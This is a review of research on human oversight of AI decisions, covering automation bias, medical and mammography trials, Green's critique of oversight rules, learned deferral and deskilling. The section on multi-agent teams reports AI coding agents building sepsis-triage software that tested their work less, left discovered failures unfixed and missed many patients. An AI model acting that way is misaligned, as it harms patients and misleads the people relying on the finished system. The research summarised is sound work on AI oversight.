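Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Their October release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experimenters had measured the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed mistakes. They also included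 only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so few of the experiments can have used the models of late 2026. Still, the same pattern has now appeared with two very different kinds of AI.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for questions on which people could correct an AI's mistakes. They gave questions on knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the test questions, the AI scored 68.9%, while the majority answer of the people who saw each question scored 49.9%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so a method that always chose correctly between their answers would have scored about 78%. The researchers' method, which used people's answers when the AI was unsure, scored 69.3%. It gained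 so little because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and where the AI was wrong, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and the AI complement each other. The participants were not specialists, and some of the questions were designed to be hard even for experts, so professionals working in their own field could do better. But models more capable than GPT-5-mini are already in use, and they make fewer errors for people to find.

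People's judgments can still be useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that when researchers gather human and AI judgments independently and combine them statistically, the result reliably beats either alone. The loss seems to arise when a person sees the advice and must decide how much weight to give it. The paper raises the possibility that part of the problem is that experiments rarely let people learn from outcomes when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since a real officer may work with the same system for years, but one of the experiments below shows that learning from outcomes is not always easy.

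### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The mammogram experiment in the first section tested the first form. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of the second, in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors. The result is still worrying, because when the AI flags nothing, readers have no recommendation to question.

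In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. Much automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a source that is usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more as advice becomes harder to check. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much thought as making one.

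*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the advice was sound for half the physicians, but for the others the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice.

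Physicians who received only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points, and on a broader score for diagnostic reasoning it was 14.0 points. Training therefore did not fully protect these doctors from unsound advice, but how much it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

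The same figures also show that the doctors corrected many errors. Someone who always copied the advice these doctors received would have been right in three of the six cases, or 50%, but the doctors were right in 76%. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. According to the formula, doctors with those rates would improve on an AI that is right less than about 87% of the time and would worsen the results of a more accurate one. This estimate is rough because real errors are rarer than planted ones, and doctors who seldom meet an error may catch a smaller share of them. By the same calculation, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment would improve only on an AI that is right less than about 72% of the time.

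The trial's registration, published by Veeva, lists causes the researchers suspected in advance: valuing efficiency over thoroughness, tiredness on long shifts, fading vigilance and a diffused sense of responsibility. The trial did not separate their effects, but each makes sense given how the work is organised. Someone who checks an AI that is right 99% of the time will, on average, confirm 99 correct answers for each error. If each check takes five minutes, finding one mistake takes more than eight hours, even if the person misses nothing. Skipping some checks is then a reasonable response when many patients are waiting. An editorial about an earlier study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, similarly warned that time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse in practice.

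Fear of blame can push people either to follow an AI's recommendation or to reject it. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. Where a hospital expects staff to use the system, agreeing with it may feel safer, because a doctor who disagrees has to explain why. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

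Doctors in ordinary practice may be less suggestible than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot and physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence about whether they would catch its errors, because the trial included no planted errors.

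How often people catch errors can also change. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw a warning light based on ratings from three other AI models scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

### Why people reject right advice

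When an AI is usually right, people can lose more accuracy by rejecting its good advice than by accepting its bad advice. The best-known medical example is a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

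Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts and others dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation. The result was better in a second trial, where GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 points on cases about how to manage a patient, though each case took them about two minutes longer, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. But *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that even these physicians did not beat the AI alone.

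More recent comparisons suggest that the gap has widened. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. These cases were unusually hard, so the results are little evidence about routine clinic work. But in cases this hard, a doctor who relies on their own reading of the written record will have trouble telling a wrong answer from a right one they would not have thought of.

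*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which reports earlier experiments by Green and Chen, shows this difficulty in more detail. In March 2019 they recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 to make predictions about loans. Participants read a short profile of each person and gave a probability, and most also saw an algorithm's prediction. Green and Chen paid them more for accurate predictions. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

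| | Release before trial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People in the best arrangement tested | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The advice helped, but people did not match the algorithm in any arrangement. They could not tell how accurate it was, or how accurate they were themselves. Confident participants did no better than hesitant ones, and did slightly worse in two of the loan arrangements. Green and Chen found only one of the ten combinations of task and arrangement in which people relied on the algorithm more when its predictions were better. In three, people relied on it more when its predictions were worse.

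People who were told the outcome after each prediction scored worst of all the groups that saw the algorithm's advice. An outcome is always yes or no, and many participants moved their predictions towards 0% or 100% after seeing the first one. When a defendant with a 30% risk commits no offence, it is easy to react as if the risk had been zero. People who judge risks for a living also see yes-or-no outcomes, so feedback on single cases may teach them the wrong lesson unless they also see results over many cases.

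Participants also weighed the advice differently by race. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than people's usual estimate, those in the standard arrangement gave it about half the weight in their final answer if the defendant was Black, and about an eighth if the defendant was white. A reviewer whose job is to correct an algorithm's bias can therefore add bias of their own. The participants were members of the public, so we can't conclude from the results how judges behave. But Green and Chen cite field studies in which US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and in which scores widened racial gaps. One possible reason for the overrides is that judges fear blame. A judge may end up in the newspaper if someone they release commits a crime, but nobody learns whether a person kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble.

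### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020), a summary of the pair's work, warned of "an empty cycle of oversight" in which people, like the operators Bainbridge described, must correct the algorithms brought in to improve on their decisions. Green developed this into a critique of the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policy documents, from the EU's data protection regulation to guidance for US courts. Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

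Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. An agency can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, as the judges did. None of the policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight define it, and the usual suggestions for achieving it have often worked poorly. Explanations, for example, can lead people to trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong.

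Green's second objection is that a rule that does not work may be worse than no rule, because it makes a flawed system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence under review partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does has no use. If the court doubted the score's accuracy or fairness, he argues, it should have examined the score instead of relying on judges to correct it.

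The rules can also shift blame down to the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief called it "[s]loppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An officer could easily improve on such a system by rejecting nearly every match, so the officer and system together would pass the test of whether the person adds accuracy. Green argues that the decision to use the system at all was more important, and that the police chief and the companies should answer for it.

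Green wants to keep people involved, but he would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. This would require experiments on how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. The burden of proof would fall on the agency's leaders rather than on whoever later fails to catch an error.

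One reply is that the evidence on overrides is more mixed than the critique implies. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Other researchers accept much of the evidence but think oversight can be made to work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes judging oversight by whether it reduces risk, and groups the factors that help or hinder it into system design, the overseers' characteristics and the conditions they work in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight can be spread across several people and organisations, and that it should reduce the risks that human intervention brings. By that standard, an agency would have to count the system's correct answers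 that its officers overturned as well as the errors they caught.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the data protection regulation, which depends on whether a human took part in the decision, with Article 14 of the newer AI Act, which requires effective oversight. On this reading, a supervisor who actively monitors an automated system may protect people better than an official who signs every decision without reviewing it. The paper concedes that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be when nobody has settled what counts as safe enough.

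These replies answer the first objection better than the second. Good oversight is possible in some settings, so an agency that wants to rely on it should have to show that it works in its own setting, much as Green proposes. But better oversight would not stop leaders from blaming front-line staff, and Green argues that it could make an unjust system harder to challenge. For example, an accurate facial recognition system with careful operators would still let the police follow people through a city.

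### Reasons for human authority that do not depend on average accuracy

Giving a person authority over an AI may be justified even if the AI alone would make fewer mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which concerns risk scores for US defendants awaiting trial, notes that people still make many consequential decisions partly to preserve human agency and accountability. People usually justify human authority by citing accountability, contested values, information the system lacks and rare but severe failures. These reasons support different kinds of authority, and not all of them support a final say on every case.

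Someone who loses a benefit or goes to jail should be able to find out why, and to ask a person who can change the decision to review it. A system's 99% average accuracy does not justify a wrong decision to the person it affects. Accountability need not mean blaming the officer who handled the case. An officer who could not have known that the system's score was wrong can do little to prevent the next error, but the managers who chose the system can change or withdraw it.

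Accountability is therefore a good argument for named leaders, recorded reasons and appeals, but a weaker one for having an officer approve every decision. Appeals also have a serious limit. Twelve of the policies Green examined give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision, but people must know about the right and have the means to use it, and the harm may already be done by then. An office that relies on appeals should also review some cases in which nobody complained.

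**Contested values.** The accuracy formula assumes that each case has a right answer. A risk score can be right or wrong about whether a defendant will miss a court date, but it can't establish how many people it is acceptable to jail to prevent one missed date or one crime. People disagree about this, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Xu and colleagues similarly say that deciding whether an AI's behaviour matches what people want must rest on human judgment, especially in unfamiliar situations.

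This is a strong reason for people to decide what a system is for and how it should weigh different harms, but it doesn't mean each judge should decide alone. Two defendants with the same record might then be treated differently because their judges hold different values, whereas a legislature can debate a rule and voters can change it. Advice may also shift a judge's priorities without the judge noticing. Experiments reviewed by Green suggest that risk scores lead judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Even a judge with full discretion may therefore partly follow the priorities of whoever chose what the score would predict.

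Individual discretion still matters where no rule can settle in advance how competing aims apply to a case. Green would leave a decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would leave it largely to the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. In mixed cases, he would keep human decisions as the default and add an algorithm only if research shows that it helps.

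A person who has **information the system lacks** can improve accuracy in particular cases rather than on average. An officer who knows that a claimant's "undeclared earnings" are compensation for an injury can reject the AI's advice in that case and still accept it in others. Such knowledge lets a person catch more errors without overturning more right answers, as the formula requires. Someone who sees only the same file as the AI is much less likely to manage this.

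Many experiments leave out this advantage. In trials built on written cases, the doctor and the AI read the same information. A doctor in a clinic can also see that a patient is in pain, or hear a relative contradict the patient's account. These trials may therefore underestimate what a doctor adds. But the advantage is not permanent, because AI systems increasingly gather information themselves. In a comparison based on patient examinations, reported by Medical Economics, AI received favourable ratings for taking a medical history 85% of the time, and physicians 50%.

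An organisation can test whether its staff have this kind of knowledge by asking them to record the fact behind each override. A colleague can check a reason such as "the payment was compensation", and if the same fact keeps coming up, the organisation can give it to the system. A reason such as "the score seemed too high" may reflect a sound instinct, but Green and Chen's participants had similar feelings about the algorithm and were mostly wrong to act on them.

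A person's final say can improve the result when an AI's failures are rare but severe, even if it lowers average accuracy. Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, although a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary second scan. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. An officer who accepts 95% of its right advice and rejects 30% of its wrong advice would catch 30 of those errors but overturn 495 right answers. The review is still worthwhile if, on average, an uncaught error would do more than 16.5 times as much harm as overturning a right answer. That could be true when an override means another scan, but is unlikely when it means refusing someone a treatment they need.

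Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching for rare events. Using a second AI as the reviewer would avoid human boredom, but Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. Some failures are also deliberate, such as when a fraudster finds a claim that fools the AI and submits it repeatedly.

An AI tends to repeat its mistakes in similar cases, so the power to stop the whole system is a better defence against these failures than the power to override single decisions. A person who spots a pattern of errors can prevent thousands more by stopping the system once, without having to judge each claim better than the AI or overturn hundreds of right answers along the way. Someone needs to notice the pattern, perhaps from a run of complaints or a sudden jump in suspended payments, and be able to stop the system without first proving that any particular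 decision was wrong.

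## How to arrange the work between people and AI

The same doctor and AI can get different results depending on who looks first, which cases the doctor reads and when the AI's advice appears. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone, who helped pool the 106 experiments, says that improving a team's results depends more on redesigning the whole process than on dividing up subtasks. Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

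### The person judges first

In one arrangement, a benefits officer reads a claim and records a decision before seeing the AI's advice. The officer can then keep the decision or change it. The advice can't influence the first decision, so the officer has a fair chance of noticing something the AI missed. The office also gets a record of the officer's first and final decisions, which it can use to check whether changing the decision improves the result.

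The main drawback is the time it takes, since the officer does the whole job on every case. Officers may also stick with their first answer, as Goh and colleagues suspected some of the doctors in their study did.

Recording a decision first is a form of "cognitive forcing", a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, designed to be wrong on a quarter of the questions, suggested answers and explained them. Depending on the form of forcing, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient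 to replace.

| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, though they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing seems to have made people reject more of both right and wrong advice. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same effects would have lowered overall accuracy.

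Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An organisation that picks a design by surveying its users could therefore end up with the one that leads them to catch the fewest errors.

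Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. Their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% when the advice was wrong. The rise among the rest, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. The participants were amateurs choosing food, so these results are a weak guide to how professionals behave. The trial in which a warning light improved physicians' scores is better evidence that a well-timed prompt can help experts.

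### Why explanations often fail

Participants who saw the suggestion straight away also saw an explanation, but they caught very few errors. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave each replacement's flavour similarity and reduction in carbohydrates. The AI made errors when it failed to recognise the most important ingredient, so it gave sensible figures for replacing the wrong ingredient. Participants could find the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but this was almost as much work as doing the task unaided.

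Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely make this effort for each piece of advice and instead form a general view of whether the AI is competent. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Adding the AI's stated confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

An explanation is more likely to help if checking it takes much less work than doing the task, as with a mark on a scan. A link to a tax record lets a benefits officer check a figure in seconds, but three fluent paragraphs on why a claim looks fraudulent may only make the officer more confident in the advice.

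### The AI as a second reader

In screening programmes where two radiologists read each scan, as in Germany, an AI can replace the second. The radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's result, and doctors meet to discuss any scan that either flags. Automation bias can't affect the first reading because the radiologist has no AI advice to follow, though it may affect the discussion. This arrangement halves the number of human readings, but no second doctor can catch a cancer that the radiologist and the AI both miss.

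A more cautious version keeps both doctors and adds the AI as a third reader. This gives the woman an extra check, but saves no reading time and can send more scans to meetings. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested both versions. The radiologists in the study could not see the AI's results, and a high enough AI score sent a scan to a meeting even if neither doctor had picked it out, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The plausible range for the gain in detection was zero to 9%, so the study is stronger evidence that the AI can safely replace a second reader than that doing so finds more cancers.

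*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation based on records from five British screening services. Replacing the second reader with Google's mammography AI cut reading time by 32% and increased cancer detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the cut-off for a suspicious score needed adjusting. Any clinic that installs such a system should expect to check the cut-off on its own scans.

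A much larger trial, known as EDITH, is under way in Britain. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Sorting cases by risk

An AI can also score every case before anyone reads it, so that people can spend more time on the few risky ones. The reader usually sees the score in the worklist. However, if the AI wrongly scores a case as safe, the reader gives it less attention and expects to find nothing.

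*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, the main randomised test of this arrangement. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. Transpara scored scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10.

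Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The trial therefore combined sorting by risk with judging first. The researchers hoped that low scores would discourage needless recalls and that high scores would make radiologists less likely to overlook a cancer.

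Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 against 262), with nearly the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). The AI group required 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692) but slightly more meetings (2,023 against 1,958). Workload was measured in readings, not hours, so the exact time saved is unclear from this figure.

Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding them early helps only if they would otherwise have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval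 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93. But the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. It did show that giving most scans a single reader, with AI support, was unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. For a programme short of radiologists, this may be the more important result.

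The trial also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while correctly clearing 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The difference in cancers caught may overstate the benefit of AI. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a cancer that would never have caused harm also raises the percentage. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the least likely to need treatment.

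Radiologists kept the final decision on whom to recall. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to have the final say. The figure shows that radiologists were not simply obeying the software, but it doesn't measure how much their judgment improved the result. The AI also made an important decision by itself when it set how many radiologists would read each scan.

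Other programmes may not get the same results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women but 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work better with the AI with practice.

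Better software may not remove the main weakness of sorting scans by risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the scans from women with interval cancers would have gone to a single reader, although some of these cancers were probably not visible yet.

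### How the German study compares

The German screening study, called PRAIM, kept two radiologists on every scan.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| How women entered the AI group | At random | When a radiologist chose to use the software |
| Radiologists per scan with AI | One or two, depending on the score | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment |
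| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3, after adjustment |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Awaiting follow-up |
| Who decided on recall | Radiologists | Radiologists, meeting as a group |

The German estimate depends heavily on its statistical adjustment. Detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it before adjustment, a gain of about 8%, compared with 17.6% after. Some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious scans. This left a disproportionate share of cancers in the comparison group. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it normal. Several checks supported their method.

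The tags may also have changed how carefully radiologists looked. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 for untagged scans and 99 for those that triggered the software's alert. Normal scans are easier to read, so some of this difference would exist without AI. But Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the normal tag may work partly through automation bias, since a doctor who sees it is less likely to recall a healthy woman. The same bias could make the doctor less likely to notice a cancer that the AI missed.

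### Deferring to a person

PRAIM's software labelled a scan normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high. Doctors read the other scans without its advice, so they had no unreliable suggestions to follow. In a more automated version of this arrangement, the AI decides the high-confidence cases itself and people see only the rest.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read, but they would have missed the 20 cancers that doctors found in those scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary reading, and recalls 15% lower. These estimates come from existing records, and doctors might read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy scans.

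Confidence alone is not the best reason to refer a case, because a person may be no better at it. Learned deferral compares the two. The system estimates how likely each is to be wrong, from past cases with known answers, and sends a case to the person when:

AI's expected error > person's expected error + cost of the person's time

All three must be in the same units. If a wrong decision on a benefit claim does £1,000 of harm on average and an officer's review costs £20, the review costs as much as a 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of error.

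| Claim | AI's expected error | Officer's expected error | Officer's error plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings match the tax records | 1% | 3% | 5% | AI |
| Unexplained payment, possibly injury compensation | 30% | 8% | 10% | Officer |
| Self-employed, with half the accounts missing | 40% | 39% | 41% | AI |

The expected cost of errors and reviews for these three claims is £510 under the rule, £560 if the officer decides all of them, and £710 if the AI does.

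The third claim shows how this rule differs from deferring whenever the AI is unsure. The AI is very unsure, but sending the claim to the officer would cost £20 to avoid an expected £10 of harm. A sensible office would ask the claimant for the missing accounts rather than let either of them guess, but the rule's only options are the AI and the officer.

Making the estimates is the hard part. An AI's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its error, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini. Officers' error rate depends on who is on duty and how tired they are, and may rise if the AI sends them only difficult claims. Officers' time is also more valuable when the queue is long, because each review then delays somebody else's payment.

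An office also has to decide how harmful each kind of error is. Wrongly stopping a family's income is usually worse than paying one false claim for another month, so a rule that counts both errors equally would send the wrong cases to officers. The office may want some limits that apply regardless of savings, such as never letting the AI suspend a payment by itself, so that a person keeps authority over those decisions even when the rule would assign them to the AI.

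### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

A system can use a similar comparison to decide when to show advice to a person who handles every case. Advice helps when it corrects the person's mistake, and does harm when it leads them to change a right answer or wastes their time. The system should show advice only when the likely benefit is greater than the likely harm.

PRAIM's alert is a simple version of this, because it appeared only after a doctor had judged a scan normal. It could lead the doctor to look again at a missed cancer, but not to drop a finding. Of the 541 women doctors recalled after accepting an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

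People may be falsely reassured when the AI flags nothing. This seems to have happened to the readers in the eye-tracking study when the AI missed a cancer. PRAIM reduced this risk because its doctors gave their verdict first. Even so, a doctor who knows that the software will flag problems may read a little less carefully.

Another option is to let people ask for advice when they want it. This avoids unwanted interruptions but relies on people knowing when they need help, and an officer who is confident but wrong has little reason to ask. In the meal experiment, this design did not differ significantly from the other two forms of forcing.

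### Teams with several AI agents

When several AI agents divide up work, they can leave a gap that none of them takes responsibility for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. In each team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent.

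With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will work from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on another task.

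The researchers had another AI read the agents' transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested their finished sepsis software less often than single agents did, were less likely to discover that it missed patients, and were less likely to try to fix the problem once they knew. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, which makes diffusion of responsibility a good explanation for that result. They accounted for only 16% of the gap on the recommender task, so much of that gap remains unexplained.

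Group chats helped with some models, but not reliably. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety was not enough either.

Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished system was safe, and could change any file to fix it. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points compared with an ordinary team. But the lead alone made little difference on the recommender. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It improved the safety score by 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 points on the recommender, although for one model it only partly closed the recommender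 gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and chose tasks on which earlier work had found that teams were less safe. The safety lead was also an AI, so the experiments do not show how well a person would do the job. A person would probably need the same responsibility for the finished system and the same power to change any part of it. Someone who approved the eight parts one at a time could easily miss that the assembled software was sending sepsis patients home, but would find out by running it on past patients' records.

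## How AI assistance affects human skill

People who use AI assistance may lose skills they once had (deskilling), fail to acquire new ones (never-skilling), or learn from the AI and improve their own skills. Trials such as MASAI measured how well radiologists read scans with AI, but not how well the same radiologists would read scans without it a few years later.

Skill comes from practice, effort and feedback, and AI can reduce or add to each of them. A benefits officer who has judged thousands of claims will forget rules and warning signs through lack of practice if an AI does the judging for the next five years. Even before then, the officer may remember everything but lose the habit of checking claims closely, because the AI usually finds the problem first. The officer can probably recover the habit in days or weeks, but will need retraining to regain lost knowledge.

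A new officer who starts work with the AI has no skill to lose yet, but may not develop it, a problem called "never-skilling". They read a recommendation, agree with it and are usually right, but miss the experience of reaching a wrong answer and working out why it was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that experienced doctors may be beginners when they meet a rare condition, so never-skilling can affect them too. The paper also describes a risk called "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. For example, an officer who sees an AI flag every large cash deposit may come to believe that large cash deposits usually mean fraud.

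AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of people who received help written by human tutors. Patient explanations are useful when someone gets stuck, but few supervisors have time to give them on every case.

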